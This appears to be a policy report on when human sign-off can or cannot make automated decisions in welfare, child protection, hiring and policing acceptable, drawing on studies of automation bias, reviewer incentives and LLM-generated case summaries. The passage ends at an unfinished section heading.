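# When human sign-off cannot make an automated decision acceptable

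## What human sign-off is and why it is thought to justify a decision

Human sign-off is a person's approval of a computer system's output before it takes effect as a decision about someone. For example, a caseworker confirms that a benefit should stop, a loan officer confirms a refusal, or a police officer accepts a face-recognition match and makes an arrest. In each case, the system has already done some or most of the sorting. Public agencies and companies use such systems in welfare, credit, immigration and criminal justice, and many laws and official policies treat human approval as what makes their use permissible.

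The reviewer is the person who gives or withholds approval, and the affected person is the person the decision concerns. Sign-off is supposed to turn a machine's output into an acceptable decision, meaning one that an authority could reasonably ask the affected person to abide by. An acceptable decision is lawful and rests on relevant reasons, the affected person can challenge it, and somebody answers for it. It can still be mistaken. For example, a tax office does a taxpayer no serious wrong if it overcharges them through an honest mistake, explains the sum on request and refunds the excess within the week. It is not obvious why a signature should make a machine's output acceptable in this sense.

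### How a score becomes a decision

Huq explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026) that machine learning systems find patterns in past cases and apply them to new ones, so their reliability depends on their data, design and testing. Most of the systems at issue give each case a number. Somebody has to choose a threshold, and the system then flags every case above it.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the British ministry that pays the working-age benefit Universal Credit, runs a fairly harmless example. Claimants write to staff through an online journal, and a tool searches their messages for words and phrases that suggest a risk of harm. According to the official record quoted by PublicTechnology (2025), the tool weights what it finds, estimates the probability that the message is urgent, and flags the message if the result passes a threshold. The flag alerts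 staff, who may then step in. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* lists quicker responses as the main benefit.

Since about 2022 the department has followed the same sequence for suspected fraud. According to Counsel, a magazine for barristers, its Advances Model, which learned from past fraudulent claims for advance payments, gives each new claim a risk score and flags those with high scores for staff to review. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, puts the volume at almost a million claims a year.

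Lowering the threshold for flagging a claim catches more fraud but also flags more honest claimants. Before a reviewer opens any file, whoever set the threshold has already determined roughly how many innocent people will be among the flagged cases.

What happens after the flag varies. Under full automation, the output takes effect without human review. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) recounts the history of one such system, MIDAS, which Michigan's unemployment agency ran. MIDAS identified suspected fraud, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often did not monitor, charged them with fraud and, if they did not respond, began taking their tax refunds and wages.

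In decision support, a person formally makes the decision. The system scores, flags, ranks or recommends, and the person is meant to weigh its output with everything else. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff see a score that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years, and they decide which families to investigate. Sign-off before effect gives the reviewer a narrower role. The system proposes a decision, such as "suspend this claim", and it takes effect when the reviewer approves it. Review on appeal happens after the decision has taken effect, and only if the affected person asks for it.

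There is no sharp line between decision support and sign-off. A public register describes Avola, a Dutch tool for assessing benefit claims, as only supporting caseworkers, who have the final say. In the workshops for *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a participant from a civil society organisation observed that the register could not show the conditions in which those caseworkers decide. They might be short of time, and they might have to write a justification, which quality assurance staff then check, whenever they depart from the tool's recommendation. A caseworker who has to explain disagreeing with the tool, but never agreeing with it, is closer to signing off its recommendations than to making the decision.

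Official assurances tend not to address the automated choice of whose case staff review. The DWP is testing a model that picks Universal Credit claims for review and says that staff will make all decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). A month earlier, the department stated in a written answer, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. Both statements can be true of a system that chooses whose files staff open. Being selected is itself a burden, as Big Brother Watch reports that the department demands documents from the people it selects, with minimal explanation.

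Human sign-off also changes what the affected person can claim in law. Since February 2026, British data protection law has provided specific safeguards for significant decisions that a system makes on its own, including rights to information, to human intervention and to contest the result. Huq points out that these safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influenced the outcome. Ordinary public law still applies to such decisions, but this gap gives agencies an obvious reason to have a person sign off.

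### The jobs a reviewer may be doing

Policy documents usually call the reviewer a "human in the loop". Crootof, Kaminski and Price, three American law professors, use the phrase for any individual involved in a single, particular decision that an algorithm helps to make. They deliberately leave effectiveness out of the definition, so someone who routinely approves outputs without examining the case is still in the loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also describes a human "on" the loop, who monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a human "over" the loop, who sets the system's objectives and reviews its aggregate performance. Sign-off puts the reviewer closest to the individual decision, which is probably why it sounds like the tightest form of control.

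Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely state what they want this person to do. They distinguish nine jobs, and five of them bear on whether a decision is acceptable.

Most people expect human sign-off to correct errors. An algorithm may get the facts wrong, reproduce a bias in its data, or give a result that is right for most people but wrong for the person concerned. For example, a program that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that transfusions are available when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood. In Michigan, a later audit found that 93 per cent of MIDAS's fraud findings were wrong when no human took part, against 44 per cent when a human reviewed them. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is only a rough guide to what review achieved. Even if review accounts for the whole gap, almost half of the accusations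 that a person reviewed were still false. To settle a lawsuit, the state then promised to involve a human in every fraud determination.

A second job of the human reviewer is to give reasons. A person who knows why a parole board refused release can decide whether to accept the refusal or challenge it. Many algorithmic systems cannot give a satisfying reason, and a human can at least offer one. But a reviewer who does not know why the system flagged the case can only make up a rationale afterwards. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which the perceived legitimacy of a legal decision fell as AI's part in it grew. A human explanation may therefore make a decision look more legitimate even if it is inaccurate, which creates some temptation to make one up.

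The reviewer may also be there to bear responsibility. That is fair if the reviewer has "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. Otherwise the reviewer is what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a system that other people designed, bought and switched on.

Respect for dignity is harder to define. The strong version of this argument holds that a human's involvement is valuable in itself, because it treats the affected person as more than data. The weaker version holds that the value depends on what the human does, such as adjusting the result to the person's circumstances or hearing an objection. The weaker version is easier to believe, because it is hard to see how a caseworker shows a claimant respect without meeting her or reading her file.

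The last of the five jobs is to slow decisions down. If a person had to approve each trade, for instance, high-frequency trading would lose its speed. In a benefits office, a two-week delay can give a claimant time to find the letter and answer it.

The remaining roles help the affected person less, or only indirectly. A human can step in when a system breaks down, or help people use it. A "warm body" is there to preserve a human job. A "stand-in" is there to show that somebody has done something about automation, and Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently stand-ins.

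These jobs need different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who gives reasons must understand how the system reached its output but does not need the power to change it. Someone who is there only to take the blame, a "liability sponge", just has to be present. An agency can therefore truthfully report that it keeps a human in the loop even when that person does nothing that would help a claimant with a bad decision. Crootof and colleagues call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see that algorithms lack judgment and that people have it, so they add a person and assume that the combination will preserve the strengths of both.

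### Forty-one policies and what they assume

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 documents from around the world that prescribe or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or proposed laws, and eight were policy guidance. The other ten concerned American risk assessment tools, in criminal justice and in Allegheny County's child welfare service.

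Twenty of the documents restrict decisions based "solely" on automated processing, mostly following the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and twelve of those give people a right to human intervention after the decision. Fourteen emphasise the reviewer's discretion. These include all ten documents about the American risk tools and Canada's directive on automated decisions, which requires a human to make the final decision when the likely impact is high. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none defines the term precisely. Green finds three ideas behind it: the reviewer can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works, and considers all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm's advice.

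Green's first objection is that people cannot do what these policies ask of them. A ban on solely automated decisions encourages agencies to add a token human. Letting people override the system does not help much if, as most of the research he reviews indicates, they are bad at telling which outputs are wrong and often make decisions worse when they override them. Understanding the outputs is also difficult, because explanations can increase people's trust in mistaken recommendations.

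Green overstates this in places. His abstract describes people as "unable" to perform the oversight functions, yet he also cites an evaluation in which Allegheny County's staff overrode many of their tool's errors. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that workers with algorithmic support made better and more equitable decisions than either the workers or the algorithm would have made alone. These findings don't undermine the claim about the burden of proof on which Green's own recommendations rest. Nobody should presume that review works in a given setting, and the agency that relies on it should have to show that it does.

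The second objection is that oversight policies give false reassurance. They make a doubtful tool look safe enough to adopt, and they shift blame from the people who chose it to the people who operate it. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise but, when criticized, described it as only a "second opinion" subject to human review. After police in Detroit arrested the wrong man on a false face-recognition match, the police chief and the technology vendors blamed the investigators. Courts can make a similar mistake. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score at sentencing if they kept their discretion, and it upheld one sentence on the ground that the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green replies that a score is useless if it may accompany only sentences the judge would have reached without it, because it can't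 improve sentencing without changing some sentences.

Unlike the first objection, this second one rests on Green's evidence of what the documents prescribe and how officials defended particular tools. Green does not test whether legislators or the public would have rejected those tools without a promise of human oversight. It is still plausible that they would have, and regulators have begun to warn against taking such reassurance from it. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), summarised by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), lists as one of twelve "myths" the belief that human supervision stops a decision from being automated.

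*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) defines its title term, by analogy with greenwashing, as the use of phrases such as "human in the loop" to present a system in the best possible light without saying what the human does. It attributes part of the problem to the metaphor. In robotics, a control loop is a real circuit in which information travels from sensors to a controller and instructions travel back. A colleague who is kept "in the loop" receives information but normally need not act. A decision about a benefit claim involves no control circuit, but the word "loop" makes it sound controlled. The paper's argument is about language, and it does not count how many deployed systems deserve the label. The paper also supplies a usable test, which is to ask whether the human is helping to train the system or taking part in live decisions and, if the decisions are live, what effect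 the human has on them and what evidence there is of that effect.

### The argument for sign-off in four premises

Official policies state that sign-off is valuable more often than they give reasons for it. The argument below is this report's own reconstruction, intended to be one that a defender of sign-off could accept.

1. The reviewer can detect wrong outputs.
2. The reviewer is free to reject them and has reason to.
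3. The affected person can get an error put right before it does serious harm.
4. The decision rests on a rule, data and a purpose that a correct decision could rest on.

According to this argument, a decision that has passed sign-off is acceptable if all four premises hold. If the first two hold, most wrong outputs never take effect. If the third holds, those that take effect anyway are dealt with. If the fourth holds, an output that counts as correct is worth acting on.

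Suppose a benefits agency runs a system over 10,000 files, and the system flags 500 claimants for suspension. Of these, 200 are no longer entitled to the money and 300 still are. A caseworker must sign each suspension before the payments stop. If the system was right to leave the other 9,500 files alone, it has judged 9,700 files correctly, and the agency can advertise an accuracy of 97 per cent even though the system is wrong about three in five of the people who stand to lose their payments.

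The caseworker does not know which of the 500 flags are wrong, and the files look much alike. Premise 1 holds only if she can get evidence that separates the 300 from the 200, such as a payslip or a tenancy agreement that the system never read. If she checks the flag against the same out-of-date record that produced it, she will confirm the error. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* describes a possible case of this kind for Avola, in which the caseworker misses stale data and an eligible person loses benefits.

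If she can tell, doing the job properly means rejecting more flags than she approves, and premise 2 requires that she can do this without suffering for it. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026 that a human's mere presence does not amount to meaningful involvement, and that the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) adds a condition from engineering, that the reviewer also needs permission and the practical power to act on that view in the time available. Crick is a chief scientific adviser in the British government but was writing in a personal capacity.

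He also observes that the operator is not the only human whose agency matters, and premise 3 concerns the claimant's. To get an error corrected, a claimant has to know that a system played a part, understand enough to dispute it, and have somewhere to take the dispute. She also needs the correction in time, since an appeal heard in the spring won't help her pay rent due on Friday. Green makes a related point that rights to human intervention after a decision put the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use those rights.

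Premise 4 differs from the first three, which assume a standard for what counts as a wrong output. Suppose the agency's rule were instead to suspend every claimant born in a certain country. The caseworker could check 500 birthplaces, find every flag accurate, and sign them all without making an error by the agency's standard, but her care would not protect the claimants from the rule. Green argues that even idealised oversight, in which reviewers follow every accurate output and override every inaccurate or biased one, could not prevent the harm of algorithms that violate human rights or entrench inequity, and would make those algorithms harder to criticise. He presents false reassurance as a consequence of poor review, but this part of the objection would still apply however much the reviewers improved.

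Sign-off can therefore fail in two ways. One is a failure of practice, in which the agency organises review badly and could fix the problem by organising it better. EDPS (2026) addresses such failures when it advises that the effectiveness of oversight depends significantly on design and implementation, and asks for more formal and robust arrangements where the risk to people is high. The fix may still take a lot of staff time. If properly reviewing each of the 500 files takes two hours, the agency needs 1,000 hours of a caseworker's time, more than half a working year, and it may have bought the system to avoid exactly that work.

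Human sign-off fails in principle when even careful, free and informed review could not justify the decision. Suspending claimants by birthplace is an example, and a breakdown of premise 4 will generally be a failure of this kind. Breakdowns of premises 2 and 3 are usually failures in practice. A breakdown of premise 1 can be either. A caseworker who misses a payslip needs more time or a better file, which is a practical problem. But if the flag is a forecast that a claimant will commit fraud next year, there may be no document today that could show the forecast to be wrong, and more time with the file would not help.

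## Whether reviewers can catch the system's mistakes

The argument for sign-off assumes that the reviewer can detect wrong outputs. Researchers have concentrated on two tendencies that might stop her. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when evidence contradicts it. A caseworker with this bias finds a payslip that conflicts with the system's flag, but stops the payments anyway because she assumes the system has information she lacks. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow the output mainly when it matches what the reviewer already believes. A caseworker who suspects foreigners of cheating might sign off on every flag against a foreign name immediately but check the others carefully.

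Both tendencies lead to wrong suspensions, but they call for different remedies. A reviewer with automation bias gives the system too much weight in every case, so it may help to show her how often the flags are wrong, or to have her record her own view before she sees them. Neither measure would do much about selective adherence. Knowing that the system often errs could make it worse, by giving a reviewer a respectable reason to reject the flags she dislikes. Somebody has to compare a reviewer's overrides across groups of claimants to find selective adherence, since each decision may look sensible by itself. That comparison could easily miss a reviewer who approves every flag.

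The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make the people overseeing them aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) doubt that awareness is enough, because a tool's design and the context in which people use it also cause the bias. They ask whether the Act should regulate the risk directly. Awareness of automation bias would also do little to help a reviewer who distrusts the system whenever it disagrees with her.

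### Experiments on following the system's advice

Some of the early evidence comes from online experiments in 2019, in which Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked lay people to predict how criminal defendants would behave, with a risk score to help them. The participants did worse than the score alone. Using the score also led them to estimate higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. Because the participants were not judges, the results only suggest what officials might do.

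Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) then tested the two biases separately. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some believed that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. This belief made no difference to how much they deferred to the prediction, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias. The result shows only that participants did not defer to an algorithm more than to an expert. They may still have deferred too much to both.

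A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were readier to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found neither bias in a third experiment, which used civil servants. Selective adherence therefore appeared in only one of the two experiments that tested for it, and not in the one whose participants make such decisions at work. Officials may still be prone to it, since an official who answers a survey about a minority teacher may well guess what the researchers are looking for.

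*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. To know which decisions were good, the researchers needed applicants whose performance they had measured, so they first had more than 500 members of the public do two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they borrowed 100 units of experimental money, invested it, received 300 and chose how much to repay the lender.

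The researchers used these results to train two kinds of system to predict who would do well. A "generic" system used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality, and it rated men well above women and Germans somewhat above Italians. A "fair" system used the same data without gender and nationality.

Each professional then looked at twelve pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. About a third worked without advice, a third saw the generic system's grades and a third saw the fair system's. The researchers told those who saw grades which system had produced them, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

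The warning did not make them more cautious. They followed the two systems equally often, though not very often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was far above the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They also rated the two systems as equally fair and accurate. How much they said they had relied on the advice was unrelated to how much they had followed it.

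The generic system nevertheless changed who got the jobs and loans. Professionals who worked alone tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared with the fair system and, according to the conference paper, became a bias against women with the generic system. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a longer account of the experiment, reports that the reversal occurred among male professionals. The generic system also made professionals less likely to choose Italians. This was true even of the Italian professionals, who had shown no such bias when they chose alone. The fair system had little effect on choices by nationality.

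Advice can pass on a bias even when people barely follow it. The professionals who had a system's help together made more than 11,000 choices, and a small push in the same direction shows up over that many choices even if nobody notices it in any single one.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals were too reluctant to take a system's advice (algorithm aversion), and that they overrode the fair system partly because of their discriminatory preferences. The data support the first claim better than the second. Professionals who had said beforehand that they preferred a certain type of applicant chose that type more often, but their preferences influenced their choices no more when they had advice than when they had none. Prejudice and the system's bias seem to have affected choices separately, which is a weaker finding than selective adherence. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making*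 (2024), a summary from the unit that ran the study, obscures this distinction when it reports that overseers ignored advice "in line with their discriminatory preferences".

The experiment also put the reviewers at a disadvantage. The researchers deliberately limited the systems to information that the professionals would see too, so the professionals had nothing else to check a grade against. Without advice, they did no better than picking applicants at random, which is not surprising, since a person's age and income reveal little about how fast she can add. But many real reviewers are in the same position, including a caseworker who has only the record that produced the flag.

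Thirteen of the professionals gave interviews afterwards. They thought they were better than a system at judging individual cases, and they doubted that it could grade an interview. One, who worked in finance in Germany, said staff could depart from a suggested risk rating if they had spoken to the customer and could justify their view. But the interviewees put their company's interests ahead of their own sense of fairness and did not want to challenge its guidelines, which is a problem of willingness more than skill. They also complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions, or the system's, had turned out well, and reviewers who never learn which flags were wrong can hardly get better at spotting them.

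In an American experiment on hiring, people followed the advice much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 online participants to choose three of five candidates for an interview, with four minutes to read the job description and the résumés. Four candidates were equally qualified, and the fifth was a decoy with a work history in a different occupation. Of the four, two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, as indicated by their names and the student and community groups on their résumés. Participants chose once without advice and three times with simulated recommendations. One set of recommendations was neutral, one was as biased as some real language models, and one completely favoured a single race.

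Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. For high-status jobs such as construction manager, the chance that a participant picked mostly white candidates was 49 per cent without advice. A moderate bias towards white candidates raised it to 75 per cent, and a moderate bias against them lowered it to 25 per cent. Severe biases moved it to 90 and 9 per cent respectively. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor changed their choices substantially when the system recommended only non-white candidates for these jobs. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson says people were "perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases" unless the bias was obvious. She also cites a survey in which 80 per cent of organisations with AI hiring tools said they rejected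 nobody without human review.

The participants were not recruiters and had little at stake. They chose the decoy in about 15 per cent of the original trials, and the researchers discarded those trials. The other four candidates were equally good, so following the system did not lead a participant to interview a worse candidate, and careful reading could not have shown that a particular recommendation was mistaken. The fault was in the pattern of recommendations. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether people can spot an individual error, but a reasonable imitation of how bias reaches a reviewer who sees one shortlist at a time.

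The 55 per cent in Europe and the 90 per cent in America measure different things, so averaging them or asking which is right would be a mistake. The European professionals knew what the system was, had money at stake and often departed from its recommendations. The Americans were short of time and had no strong reason to prefer one qualified candidate to another. In both experiments, though, a biased system led to more biased decisions even though a human made the final choice. Neither group of reviewers would meet the EDPS standard for effective oversight, which requires a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or promoting fairness.

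### How many mistakes a reviewer would have to catch

None of these experiments yields a catch rate that an agency could apply to its own files, but an agency can work out how high the rate would need to be. In the benefits agency example, the system flags 500 claimants for suspension, 200 correctly and 300 wrongly. If caseworkers catch 30 per cent of the wrong flags and never clear a correct one, they save 90 people from wrongful suspension. The other 210 still lose money they are entitled to, and they outnumber the 200 whose payments the agency is right to stop.

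The outcome depends on the share of wrong flags that reviewers catch and the share of correct flags that they clear by mistake.

| Wrong flags caught | Right flags cleared by mistake | People wrongly suspended | People rightly suspended | Share of suspensions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| 30% | 0% | 210 | 200 | 51% |
| 30% | 30% | 210 | 140 | 60% |
| 60% | 0% | 120 | 200 | 38% |
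| 60% | 20% | 120 | 160 | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 30 | 200 | 13% |
| 90% | 20% | 30 | 160 | 16% |

A caseworker who catches 30 per cent of the wrong flags but also clears 30 per cent of the right ones does no better than if she rejected three flags in ten at random, without opening the files. Fewer people lose their benefits than if she had signed everything, but the suspensions she approves are as likely to be wrong as they would be without her review. Her override rate, the share of outputs she rejects, is 30 per cent. If 60 per cent of the flags are wrong, a much better reviewer who catches the same number of wrong flags and clears no right ones has an override rate of only 18 per cent. An agency that cites frequent overrides as proof that its staff exercise judgment therefore leaves out the important figure, how many of those overrides were correct.

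When most flags are wrong, reviewers can catch a high share of the mistakes and still leave many wrong decisions in place. The caseworkers would have to catch at least 278 of the 300 wrong flags, without clearing any correct ones, to bring the share of wrong suspensions below one in ten. Similarly, in the audit of MIDAS, Michigan's unemployment system, the share of fraud findings that were false fell from 93 to 44 per cent. For review alone to explain that fall, reviewers would have had to catch about 94 per cent of the false accusations without clearing anyone guilty. Such a high catch rate would be remarkable, which makes it more likely that the reviewed cases were different from the start.

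The table counts each person equally, but a wrong suspension may matter much more than a wrong clearance. If a caseworker clears 40 right flags by mistake, the agency keeps paying 40 people who are no longer entitled and can review their claims again next month. A claimant who wrongly loses her income may not be able to wait that long. The balance is different in child protection, where a wrongly cleared report can leave a child in danger. The number of right flags a reviewer may lose to catch the wrong ones depends on how each kind of mistake affects people, which the accuracy figures don't measure.

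### When review makes an accurate system worse

Someone who favours automation could instead conclude that reviewers who can't tell good outputs from bad ones should leave the system alone, because their interference will only make the results worse. Some evidence supports this. In the lending half of the European experiment, the applicants whom the generic system recommended would have repaid about 120 units on average, while those whom the professionals chose with its help repaid about 110. In the hiring half, the system's picks completed 65 sums and the professionals' picks 60. Walter (2023) cites research on American judges who commonly overruled risk scores to the disadvantage of defendants. According to that research, their jurisdictions could have locked up considerably fewer people, with no loss to public safety, if the judges had followed the scores.

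Review can add more mistakes than it removes. Suppose the benefits agency improves its system until 450 of the 500 flags are right and 50 are wrong. Caseworkers who catch 30 per cent of the wrong flags and clear 10 per cent of the right ones now correct 15 mistakes and make 45 new ones. Review reduces the total number of mistakes only if caseworkers clear more wrong flags than right ones. This gets harder as the system improves, because there are fewer wrong flags to catch and more right ones to clear by mistake. Here, caseworkers who catch 15 wrong flags would have to clear fewer than 15 of the 450 right ones, or about 3 per cent, to reduce the total.

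This is a sound objection to careless overriding, but the severity of the mistakes matters as well as their number. The 15 corrections keep 15 households from losing their income, while the 45 new mistakes cost the agency some money that it may be able to recover. An agency could reasonably accept the 45 new mistakes in order to prevent the other 15.

How a system achieves its accuracy also matters. In both halves of the European experiment, the generic system, which used gender and nationality, made recommendations that earned more than the fair system's. A bank employee who followed the generic system would have made the most money and helped to discriminate against women and Italians. If she had overridden it to treat them equally, her results would have looked worse on the only measure the game rewarded. Anyone who claims that a reviewer has made an accurate system worse therefore has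 to say first what the system is allowed to take into account.

Even where the objection succeeds, it does not support sign-off, because approval by reviewers who add more mistakes than they remove does not make the decisions acceptable. An agency might still defend the decisions by arguing that the system is very accurate, but it would have to prove that accuracy and could not rely on the reviewer's signature instead.

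### What the child-welfare screeners could see

The best evidence that reviewers can catch mistakes comes from Allegheny County, where call workers use a risk tool to screen reports about children. For a time, a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some of the inputs to its scores, so workers saw some scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown, and found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.

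Some of these overrides needed a supervisor's approval, because the tool labelled the highest-risk reports "mandatory screen-in" and workers could not drop them on their own. Even in those cases, workers were less inclined to follow wrong scores than correct ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found no racial gap in how closely workers followed the tool. Selective adherence might have produced such a gap.

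Unlike the European professionals, the workers had other information to compare with the score. They had heard the call, which the score did not reflect, and they could open the family's records. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarises the research, stresses that those records held the correct version of the information that the tool had miscalculated. The workers were also free enough to act on what they knew from other sources, and they sent some families for investigation despite low scores. A worker only had to notice that the score did not fit the family, which she could do without understanding the tool or knowing that it had a fault.

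Workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores, but they may still have accepted many of them. Case records could also expose these errors, because a miscalculated history conflicts with the real one. A score computed correctly from data that overstate the danger in poor families might not conflict with anything in the file.

Some evidence suggests that experienced workers can correct for that sort of bias too. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes later research on the same tool, which found that its scores alone would have led to racially biased decisions and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. Scores can also reduce bias in workers' decisions. In *Better Together?*, the field experiment in which workers with a tool outperformed both workers alone and the tool alone, access to the scores reduced unwarranted racial disparities in investigations of low-risk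 children. A low score may have led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of judging her by a stereotype.

These results are compatible with the discouraging ones from the laboratory. The child-welfare workers knew things about each family that the tool did not include, and the tool drew on thousands of earlier cases, more than any worker could remember. In the European experiment, the person and the system used the same few facts, so neither could correct much. An agency that wants to rely on its reviewers to catch errors should therefore be able to name evidence that they have and the system lacks, such as a phone call, a home visit or a conversation with the claimant. If it can't, its reviewers are probably about as likely to catch errors as the bankers were.

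### Reviewing a summary instead of a file

A newer use of AI may remove that evidence. Public services have begun to use language models to summarise documents, draft reports and assess cases in prose. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, examine this change in policing and argue that the way people review earlier tools does not work for language models. With a risk score or a face-recognition match, the system does one limited job and the reviewer does another. She judges whether the result makes sense given what she knows about the case, rather than checking the system's calculations.

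When a system summarizes a case for a reviewer, it replaces the part of her work that would have taught her the case. To find a mistake in the summary, she must already know what it should contain, or read the documents and work it out. Reading them repeats the work the system was supposed to save her. If she does neither, she can only judge whether the summary is plausible, and language models are very good at writing plausible text.

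A neighbour might report two children who seem to be alone every evening, and add towards the end of the call that their grandmother has just moved in. A worker who took the call would remember the grandmother when an alarming score appeared. Another worker, reading a generated summary that leaves her out, would find a clear account of two neglected children that contains nothing false. Relins and Birks point out that a text can mislead even when no single element of it is wrong. Summaries can also mislead through their choice of words, for instance if they tend to call people from one ethnic group "aggressive" and people from another "distressed" for the same behaviour.

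Asking the model to explain itself is a weak safeguard. Relins and Birks cite experiments in which language models gave orderly reasons that did not reflect what had determined their answers. An officer may trust a well-written paragraph as she would a colleague's work, whereas a risk score looks like something she needs to interpret. Some summaries also escape review because nobody regards them as decisions. A force may treat an incident summary as routine paperwork, even though a supervisor may later rely on it when deciding whether to act on a concern about somebody's safety.

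Relins and Birks overstate the problem when they call human review "conceptually incoherent" for many of these tasks. Checking a text often takes less time than writing it. If each statement in a summary refers to a page of the file, a reviewer can look up the important ones in a few minutes and catch those that are false. She can't catch omissions this way, because a missing fact has no reference to follow. To find those, she has to read the file, or at least the parts where she would expect facts in the person's favour. Relins and Birks argue from the nature of the technology and do not measure how often generated summaries mislead police staff or how often the staff notice. As models improve, their summaries will presumably leave out less. But a reviewer who has found nothing wrong with the last fifty summaries has little reason to open the file behind the next one, so the omissions that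 remain may be harder to catch.

At the benefits agency, a summary could remove the caseworker's one advantage, which was access to evidence the system had never read. If a model now condenses each file into a paragraph and leaves out a payslip, the paragraph will be consistent with the flag, and she will have no reason to doubt either. The agency can tell her to read the files as well, but then review will again take 1,000 hours.

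## Why reviewers approve without reviewing

The argument for sign-off assumes that a caseworker who finds a payslip contradicting an automated flag is free to reject the flag and has reason to. She usually has the formal freedom, because the software lets her reject it. Whether she has reason to depends on how her employer counts her work, what it makes her write down, and which of her mistakes anyone will notice.

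### What disagreement costs the reviewer

Rejecting a flag usually takes longer than approving it. Suppose the caseworker has to clear 40 files in an eight-hour day, which gives her 12 minutes for each. She can approve a flag in a minute. To reject one, she has to phone the claimant, wait for a document and write up what she learned, which takes an hour. If three in five flags are wrong, as at the benefits agency in the earlier example, rejecting the 24 wrong ones would take her 24 hours, three times her working day.

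An output target makes this shortage of time her personal problem. If her manager counts only the files she clears, an approval counts as much as a rejection and takes much less time. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that under time pressure and productivity targets it becomes "socially and cognitively rational" to rely on the system. Spatola, a social psychologist, also reports from his own research that people who received direct answers from a system relied on it more over time and were then worse at noticing even obvious errors. He gives no figures for the size of the effect or how quickly it sets in. If the effect holds in a benefits office, a caseworker who spends a year approving files without time to check them may miss the payslip even when she does have time.

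*Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders and industry observers are beginning to fear "automation complacency", in which bored staff miss the mistakes of models that seldom make any. This is a fear rather than a measured effect, but it is plausible. If one output in a hundred is wrong, a reviewer has to read about a hundred files to find one mistake, and the other 99 feel like a waste of time.

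When reviewers must justify overrides but not approvals, as caseworkers using the Dutch tool Avola might have to, disagreeing with the tool takes more effort. There is a decent reason for such a rule, since unexplained overrides can hide prejudice and an agency needs to know why its staff depart from a tool it paid for. The agency could make the effort more equal by requiring a sentence of explanation for approvals too, but staff with 40 files to clear would probably soon paste in the same sentence every time.

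Blame for mistakes is just as uneven. If the caseworker rejects a flag and the claimant turns out not to be entitled, the file contains her name, her note and the system's contrary advice. If she approves a wrong flag, she has followed the system's advice and done what her colleagues do, and the mistake comes to light only if the claimant disputes it and wins. According to Fox Rothschild's summary, the European Data Protection Supervisor recommends that operators be able to act independently "without fear of repercussions". That would reduce the personal risk of overriding the system, but it would not help anyone notice wrong approvals.

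Finally, the employer may gain from one kind of mistake. An insurer keeps the money when a reviewer wrongly refuses a claim, and loses it when she wrongly pays one. It can encourage her to refuse claims without telling her to, by looking hard for wrongful payments and leaving customers to find the wrongful refusals.

### A model of the decision to sign

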